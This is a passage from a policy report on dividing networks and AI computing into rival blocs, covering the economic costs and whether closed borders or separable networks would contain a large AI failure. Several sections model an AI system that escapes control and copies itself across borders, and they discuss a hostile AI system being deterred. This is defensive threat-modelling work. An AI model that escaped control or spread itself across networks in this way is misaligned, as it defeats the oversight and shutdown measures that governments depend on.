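However, closing a national network has serious weaknesses as a defence. Attackers can rent a server or take over a computer inside the target country so that their traffic looks domestic. Defenders would lose foreign security updates and warnings, as the organisations that disconnected during the Morris worm did. The British agency also found that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This finding is an argument for improving computer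 security before closing national networks.

This autumn's attacks are more likely to lead to restrictions on AI models than to network closures. No government seems to have closed its network because of them. According to the British agency, attackers have been using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to closed ones. Closed-model developers can respond by checking customers' identities more strictly, which would probably exclude more foreign users. Governments may also try to restrict new open-weight models.

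### Costs, suppliers and customers that hold computing together

The strongest force against separation is that no country can make an advanced AI chip alone. A typical chip has an American design and South Korean memory, and is made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona, but its factories there will still depend on machines and materials from abroad. An American bloc would therefore have to include several other countries, and a Chinese bloc would have to duplicate what those countries do.

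Concentration among suppliers also gives the United States and China leverage over each other. American controls work because so few companies can make the best chips. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, Tan notes, and these are vital to American defence companies. When Washington extended its controls to more Chinese-owned companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in such magnets. Both governments then suspended their measures in a truce, which Garcia Herrero writes ends on 10 January 2027. Mutual dependence has so far limited the measures each government takes, but it also gives both a reason to rely less on the other.

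Companies that sell abroad want to keep doing so, and governments sometimes agree. When the US Commerce Department allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia argues that foreign developers who use American chips become tied to American technology. Trade in services is a broader reason to keep markets open. The World Trade Organization put exports of services delivered over computer networks at $4.25 trillion in 2023, almost 14 per cent of world exports. Closed blocs would put part of that trade at risk, including sales by the American cloud companies that Europe worries about.

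Open-weight models cross borders easily. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. An American company can run such a model on its own servers without sending data to China, which removes one of the main objections to using it. But open-weight models also make it easier for a country to do without foreign cloud services, which makes separate computing systems more practical even when countries use the same models.

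Many states would prefer to buy from both sides. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that American and Chinese technology companies have promised to invest billions of dollars in Southeast Asia. Tan cites analysts who fear that cloud controls will push such countries toward Chinese suppliers. Malaysia's quick compliance suggests otherwise for now, but Chinese companies have few AI chips to spare for export. Malaysia might choose differently if Huawei had plenty to sell.

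### How far separation has gone at each layer

| Layer | State in December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Under way between the United States and China | Chinese factories that can make better chips, or a trade deal |
| Data centres and cloud | Starting between the United States and China, slow in Europe | How many licences Washington grants, and whether Europe finds the money |
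| Data | Under way, but country by country | Agreements that let data move among allies |
| Models | Under way for closed models, stalled for open-weight ones | Bans on foreign open-weight models |
| Cables | Limited to new routes | Orders to close existing cables |
| Standards | Stalled for internet protocols, possible for chip software | Wide use of Huawei's software outside China |

China will likely train most of its models on its own chips, and American companies will likely refuse to serve it. Much of this has already happened, and both governments want it to continue. Full blocs, largely closed to outsiders at every layer, are less likely. The American side is hardly a bloc while Europe is spending money to depend less on the United States, and it is hard to name a country other than China that relies mainly on Chinese chips.

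Control of one layer also makes it easier to control the next. A country with its own chips can build its own cloud, and can then more easily keep foreign models out. China's chip industry is advanced enough to have this effect. Europe is trying to start with data centres, which leaves it dependent on foreign chips.

### What a large AI failure would add

A large failure would probably affect models most. If a Chinese open-weight model escaped control, Western governments would have a much better reason to ban Chinese models than they have today. If an American system failed, Beijing could justify excluding American AI altogether, and European supporters of domestic suppliers would gain an argument that does not depend on trade. Cutting network connections in an emergency would also force customers to find substitutes. China already has most of the ones it would need, but Europe does not,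 so Europe would have strong reasons to reconnect to American clouds.

After a disaster, states might demand chips that report their location or stop working without a valid licence, and these remedies could divide computing as much as the failure itself. In July 2025, when members of the US Congress were proposing location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. If the US government alone controlled the licences, every other government would have a reason to avoid American chips, including some that now have no wish to avoid them.

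A failure could also lead rivals to cooperate, since neither Washington nor Beijing could find every copy of an escaped system alone. Komaitis warns that competing technological spheres would be less able to work together on shared risks. The two sides therefore have a reason to agree on how to cooperate while they still use much of the same technology. The outcome would depend heavily on whether governments believed the failure was an accident. If they could not tell, as in RAND's exercise, they would probably restrict each other's chips and models first and look for common rules later.

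## What separate blocs would cost and whether they would contain AI failures

Dividing networks and computing into blocs would make most countries poorer. Estimates of the loss run from under 1 per cent of output to about 12 per cent. Governments might still accept such a loss if closed borders stopped AI failures from spreading, but failures could also be more common in a divided world and take longer to detect.

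### Estimates of the economic loss

The main estimates cover different kinds of separation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked only at rules on data flows. It used the World Trade Organization's Global Trade Model, according to the think tank ITIF (2025). Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, studied trade in high-tech goods for the IMF. They combined the IMF's model of the world economy, a trade model of 165 countries, and data on how research in one country raises productivity in others.

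*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) models the end of nearly all trade between two blocs, assuming that countries learn from the goods they import. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) covers finance as well as trade. Its modelling, by the consultancy NERA, includes tariffs and the productivity lost through investment restrictions or exclusion from payment systems.

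| Source | What the scenario cuts | Loss | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Data flows between blocs | 0.94% of world GDP (4.53% if every country keeps its data at home) | World total only |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | High-tech trade between rival technology hubs | About 5% of GDP in many economies | China, if all OECD countries cut it off |
| Góes and Bekkers | Nearly all trade between a Western and an Eastern bloc | By 2040, 1–8% of real income in the West and 8–12% in the East | India and other poorer countries in the Eastern bloc |
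| World Economic Forum | Trade, investment and finance, in the worst case | 6.4% of world output | Countries outside the blocs, at 10.7% |

The figures differ partly because some scenarios cut trade far more than others. Góes and Bekkers raised trade costs until trade between the blocs fell by 98 per cent. When they applied the same barrier only to electronics, which is closer to the present split over chips, the losses were 0.4 to 1.9 per cent.

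Assumptions about whether countries can learn from imports matter about as much. In the same model, India loses 1 to 2 per cent if they cannot and 7 to 10 per cent if they can. The model also puts India in the Eastern bloc because of India's votes at the United Nations, which are weak evidence of whose technology it would use.

The cost also depends on whether countries can find new suppliers. In *The Price of De-Risking*, Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues (2024) examined what would happen if trade integration between China and OECD members fell back to its level in 2000. They estimated that the world would lose 4.5 per cent of GDP in the long run if countries made the goods at home, but at most 1.8 per cent if they bought them from other countries.

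The estimate also depends on what blocs are compared with. The OECD says its figure for data blocs is low because data rules are already fragmented, so blocs would change less than one might expect. If all countries adopted open rules with safeguards, world GDP would rise by 1.77 per cent, and poorer countries could gain over 4 per cent. World GDP would be about 2.7 per cent lower under blocs than under those open rules. Abolishing data rules altogether would reduce GDP by nearly 1 per cent, because people would trust online services less.

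IMF staff have put the cost of trade fragmentation at 0.2 to 7 per cent of world output, and at 8 to 12 per cent in some countries if technology separates too, according to RTTNews. The World Economic Forum estimates that existing fragmentation costs $213 billion to $307 billion a year, or 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of world output, which would put the world near the bottom of the IMF's range. The estimates overlap, so they can't be added together. For a split confined to computing and data, a loss of 1 to 5 per cent of output seems a reasonable guess.

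### What countries would lose in AI

None of the four estimates in the table seems to model AI separately. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) does, using the same IMF model as the two papers by Cerdeiro's teams. In its more optimistic scenario, AI raises world GDP by nearly 4 per cent over ten years, with gains of 5.6 per cent in the United States and 3.5 per cent in China.

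A further scenario limited access to AI technology for low-income countries and for all emerging economies except China. The gain in those countries fell by about 1 percentage point on average, while the gain in rich countries and China barely changed. In this scenario, the American gain was more than three times that of low-income countries.

*AI Meets Trade* found that OECD and G20 countries that are slow to adopt AI can still benefit by importing goods and services that AI has made cheaper elsewhere. In the paper's central scenario, annual growth in income per person is 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points higher. Division into blocs would leave slow adopters with fewer countries to buy from.

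Forecasts of AI's benefits vary even more than estimates of what blocs would cost. The WTO's 2025 report forecast a gain of 12 to 13 per cent of world GDP by 2040 if markets stay open, according to Suryamurthy's *AI Could Lift World Trade Nearly 40 Percent by 2040*. AI has advanced a great deal since these estimates, so losing access to it would probably cost more now.

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) treats AI equipment as a separate kind of capital that becomes harder to finance across borders as political distance grows. It estimates that moderate fragmentation costs the equivalent of 0.42 to 1.02 per cent of lifetime consumption, and extreme fragmentation about five times as much. Countries behind in AI lose at least four times as much as those ahead. Within countries, the poorest fifth of households lose 1.25 per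 cent and the richest fifth 0.5 per cent.

The paper's exact figures deserve less weight than the IMF's. Its formula implies a barrier to foreign investment about one and a half times as high under extreme fragmentation as under moderate fragmentation, but the paper gives a figure nearly four times as high. But its finding that poorer countries lose more agrees with most of the other models.

None of these estimates seems to include the cost of a large AI failure or any benefit from containing one, so the safety argument for blocs needs a separate calculation.

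### Whether closed borders would stop a failure

Suppose a failing system makes r successful crossings a day into another bloc, on average, and defenders find and stop it after T days. The chance that it has reached the other bloc by then is

1 − exp(−r × T)

where exp is the exponential function. If the system crosses once every two days (r = 0.5) and defenders take four days to find it (T = 4), the chance is 86 per cent. If separation removes nine-tenths of the crossings, r falls to 0.05 and the chance falls to 18 per cent.

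That would be a large benefit, but the numbers are invented and the formula makes two generous assumptions. It assumes that crossings are independent, but a system that finds a gap in a filter can use it again. It also assumes that closing most routes doesn't change how hard a system tries the rest, but the system may try harder. The number of crossings could then fall by much less than nine-tenths.

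The comparison also assumes that defenders would find the failure just as quickly after separation. They might not, because rival blocs would share fewer incident reports. Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, which a developer in a hostile bloc might never have heard about. If detection took 12 days instead of four, the chance of a crossing would rise from 18 to 45 per cent, and at 40 days separation would no longer have an advantage.

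Closed borders are also much less useful against a fast system. The 500-gigabyte model in the earlier example takes only minutes to copy over a good connection. If such a system made an average of ten crossings a day, blocking nine-tenths of them would leave an average of one a day, and the system would have a 98 per cent chance of crossing within four days. Blocs would help most against slow failures, such as a chain of errors that passes between companies through occasional transactions.

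The division now under way has left the networks connected, so r has probably hardly changed. Countries could pay much of the cost of separate blocs without containing AI failures. Incompatible chips might help a little, but a system that is good at programming could probably adapt itself to them.

### More developers and more failures

Separate blocs would each want their own frontier AI. If three blocs each build a system with a 2 per cent chance of a large failure in any year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

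1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 per cent

With a single developer it would be 2 per cent. The table combines these figures with the earlier ones for crossings. It assumes that a failure has an 86 per cent chance of reaching each of the other blocs when networks are connected, and an 18 per cent chance when they are separate.

| Case | At least one failure starts in a year | An average bloc suffers a failure in a year |
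|---|---|---|
| Connected, one bloc builds frontier AI | 2% | 1.8% |
| Connected, all three build it | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Separate, all three build it | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Separate, all three build it and racing doubles the risk | 11.5% | 5.4% |

The case for blocs therefore depends heavily on what would happen without them. If all three blocs would build frontier AI anyway, separation halves the risk to each. If they build it only because of separation, each is worse off than in a connected world with one developer. The United States and China already have frontier developers, so separation might add only a European one. The argument that separation multiplies the sources of failure is therefore weaker than the rise from 2 to 5.9 per cent suggests.

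Racing is a more serious worry. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), warns of an all-out race in which each state expects that whichever builds human-level AI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Governments that can see little of each other's progress may assume their rivals are ahead and cut back on testing. In the table, doubling the yearly risk is enough to cancel the whole benefit of separation.

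Separate blocs would also share fewer suppliers that could stop a failing system. As Weymouth notes in *Digital Disintegration*, a handful of companies control access to key AI technologies. If a failing system depends on an American cloud company, that company can cut it off in many countries. With separate clouds and chips, each bloc would have to cut the system off itself. But states are separating partly because they fear suppliers' power to cut off access, and they are unlikely to stay dependent just to make a shutdown easier.

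One good argument for blocs is that varied systems do not all fail in the same way. If every country relies on the same model, a single flaw can disable all of them at once. If three blocs have independent systems that each fail in 2 per cent of years, all three would fail in the same year only 0.0008 per cent of the time. Real systems would be less independent, because developers use similar methods and training data, and some train their models on other models' answers.

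The other reply is that an undamaged bloc can help a damaged one recover. On the earlier figures, a failure in a connected world would reach both of the other blocs 75 per cent of the time. In a divided world it would reach both about 3 per cent of the time, ignoring spread from the second bloc to the third. A divided world would therefore nearly always have at least one bloc with working factories, clean software and staff to spare.

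Blocs would still need some connection to each other to provide that help. France and Morocco were able to help restart Spain's grid in 2025 because power lines already connected them to it. The different chips, software and standards that would keep a failure out of a bloc would also make recovery harder, because spare equipment from one bloc might not work in another. A government might also refuse a rival's engineers.

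### Networks that can separate but normally stay connected

A middle course is to leave networks connected but prepare to separate them quickly. RAND's 2026 work on resilience supports the general idea, but not a particular network design. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life and compares them to fires that start small and spread. Countries therefore need "firebreaks" to limit the spread, and the means to fight the fires that start.

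Jackson takes the reasoning from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. In a tightly coupled system, the parts affect one another with little slack in time or capacity. Separable networks would add some slack, but they would not make the AI itself any safer.

Temporary cuts should be much cheaper than permanent blocs. World output is about $108 trillion a year, based on World Economic Forum figures, so the OECD's estimated loss of 0.94 per cent from data blocs alone would be roughly $1 trillion a year. If preparing networks to separate cost 0.05 per cent of output, a figure assumed here for illustration, that would be $54 billion a year. A worldwide cut lasting a week would cost about $207 billion, using the earlier method for national shutdowns and assuming that a tenth of the economy is digital. With a 5.9 per cent chance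 of needing such a cut each year, the expected cost would be about $12 billion a year. Even if false alarms also caused one cut every year, the total would be $273 billion a year, just over a quarter of the cost of data blocs.

Unlike a closed border, a separable network gives no protection until somebody has noticed the failure and ordered the cut. With r at 0.5, states would have to detect the system and separate in just under ten hours (0.4 days) to hold the chance of a crossing to 18 per cent. The reconstructed treaty allows up to 24 hours for cutting traffic between countries. By then the chance would be 39 per cent, even if officials had detected the failure at once.

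Better monitoring is therefore the most important requirement. A few permanent restrictions, particularly on connections between AI data centres and the open internet, would also help. If these restrictions halved the number of crossings, states would have about 19 hours instead of ten. Ordinary traffic could still move freely, so most of the economic benefit of a connected internet would remain.

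Each country would also need local copies of basic services such as DNS, and its banks and hospitals would need arrangements to operate for days without foreign cloud services. Operators would have to practise disconnecting and reconnecting, and keep their equipment compatible with foreign equipment.

Gruetzemacher also proposes preparations outside the networks, with priority for food, medicine supply chains and spare power capacity. These are meant to reduce the harm a shutdown would do. Officials who expect that harm to be manageable are more likely to order a shutdown when they need one. Gruetzemacher thinks credible preparations might also deter a hostile AI system by making its success less certain. This is speculative, and the case for the preparations does not depend on it.

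Separable networks can also make censorship easier, as Iran's has done. Democracies could reduce this danger by preparing to cut connections at AI data centres and individual carriers instead of at a national gateway. This would take longer to coordinate but be harder to misuse.

### Who would pay

AI developers and cloud companies should probably pay for separating and monitoring their own data centres, since their systems create much of the risk. Governments would have to pay for hospitals, emergency communications and exercises, because no company profits from these. Carriers would need a legal duty or a subsidy, and would pass some of the cost on to customers. Jackson expects the mix of regulation and market incentives to vary by country.

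Each country would still be tempted to spend too little. If Germany can isolate a failing data centre within an hour, Poland is safer too but has paid nothing. The reconstructed treaty's compensation fund could cover part of the shortfall by paying for preparations in poorer countries as well as for damage afterwards.

Jackson offers governments a more selfish reason to pay for resilience, which is that it may give them a competitive advantage. If AI brings a leading country benefits of 100 a year and costs of 95 from accidents and disruption, the country gains 5 a year. A rival that starts five years later but has costs 5 per cent lower, at 90.25, gains 9.75 a year. Its total gain overtakes the leader's about ten years after the leader started. The advantage is this large only because costs nearly equal benefits. If the leader's costs were 10, the same 5 per cent saving would add just 0.5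 a year, and the rival's late start would matter far more.

### Countries that belong to no bloc

Countries outside the blocs could do well if both sides let them trade freely. Part of the 2021 IMF study by Cerdeiro and colleagues isolates the effect of moving production to less efficient places. When China and the United States stop trading high-tech goods, Malaysia's potential output rises by 0.4 per cent because it picks up some of the trade. When every country has to join the side it trades with most, Malaysia loses 1.5 per cent, and Germany goes from no change to a loss of 3.3 per cent. Mexico gains in both cases because most of its trade is with the United States and it faces less competition there.

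Malaysia's quick compliance with the American chip rule suggests that such countries may not be free to choose their bloc. The choice can also be expensive. When Góes and Bekkers moved Latin America from the Western bloc to the Eastern one in their simulation, its losses were 100 to 150 per cent larger, mainly because it could no longer learn from the most productive suppliers.

Some economists are more hopeful about "connectors", countries that keep links with several blocs. Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AI in a Fragmenting World*, find that connectors could even do better than in a world without fragmentation. To do so, they would need lower trade costs for AI products, better preparation for adopting AI, and some capacity of their own. Toledo and Montes-Rojas estimate that connectors gain 0.35 to 0.72 per cent of lifetime consumption under moderate fragmentation, but effectively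 nothing when the blocs separate completely.

The World Economic Forum's figure of 10.7 per cent applies to that kind of extreme case. Most countries outside the blocs are poorer and have small capital markets, so they depend more on money from abroad. The Forum suggests regional integration as a partial remedy, such as Africa's free trade area and shared payment system. These could keep money moving within Africa, but they would not supply advanced chips.

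Jackson points out that severe accidents in other countries' AI systems would also harm countries that gain little from AI. A connector would be especially exposed because it would have links to every bloc and probably less money for monitoring than any of them.

A country connected to both blocs could also let a failure spread between them. Suppose two blocs cut all their direct links but both stay connected to Malaysia, and a failing system crosses each of these connections once every two days on average. The chance that it reaches the second bloc within four days is 59 per cent. The blocs would then have good reason to press Malaysia to filter its traffic or choose a side, and either would reduce what it earns as a connector. They could instead pay for Malaysia to monitor its networks and disconnect quickly when a failure occurs, which would protect both blocs and let Malaysia keep trading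 with each.
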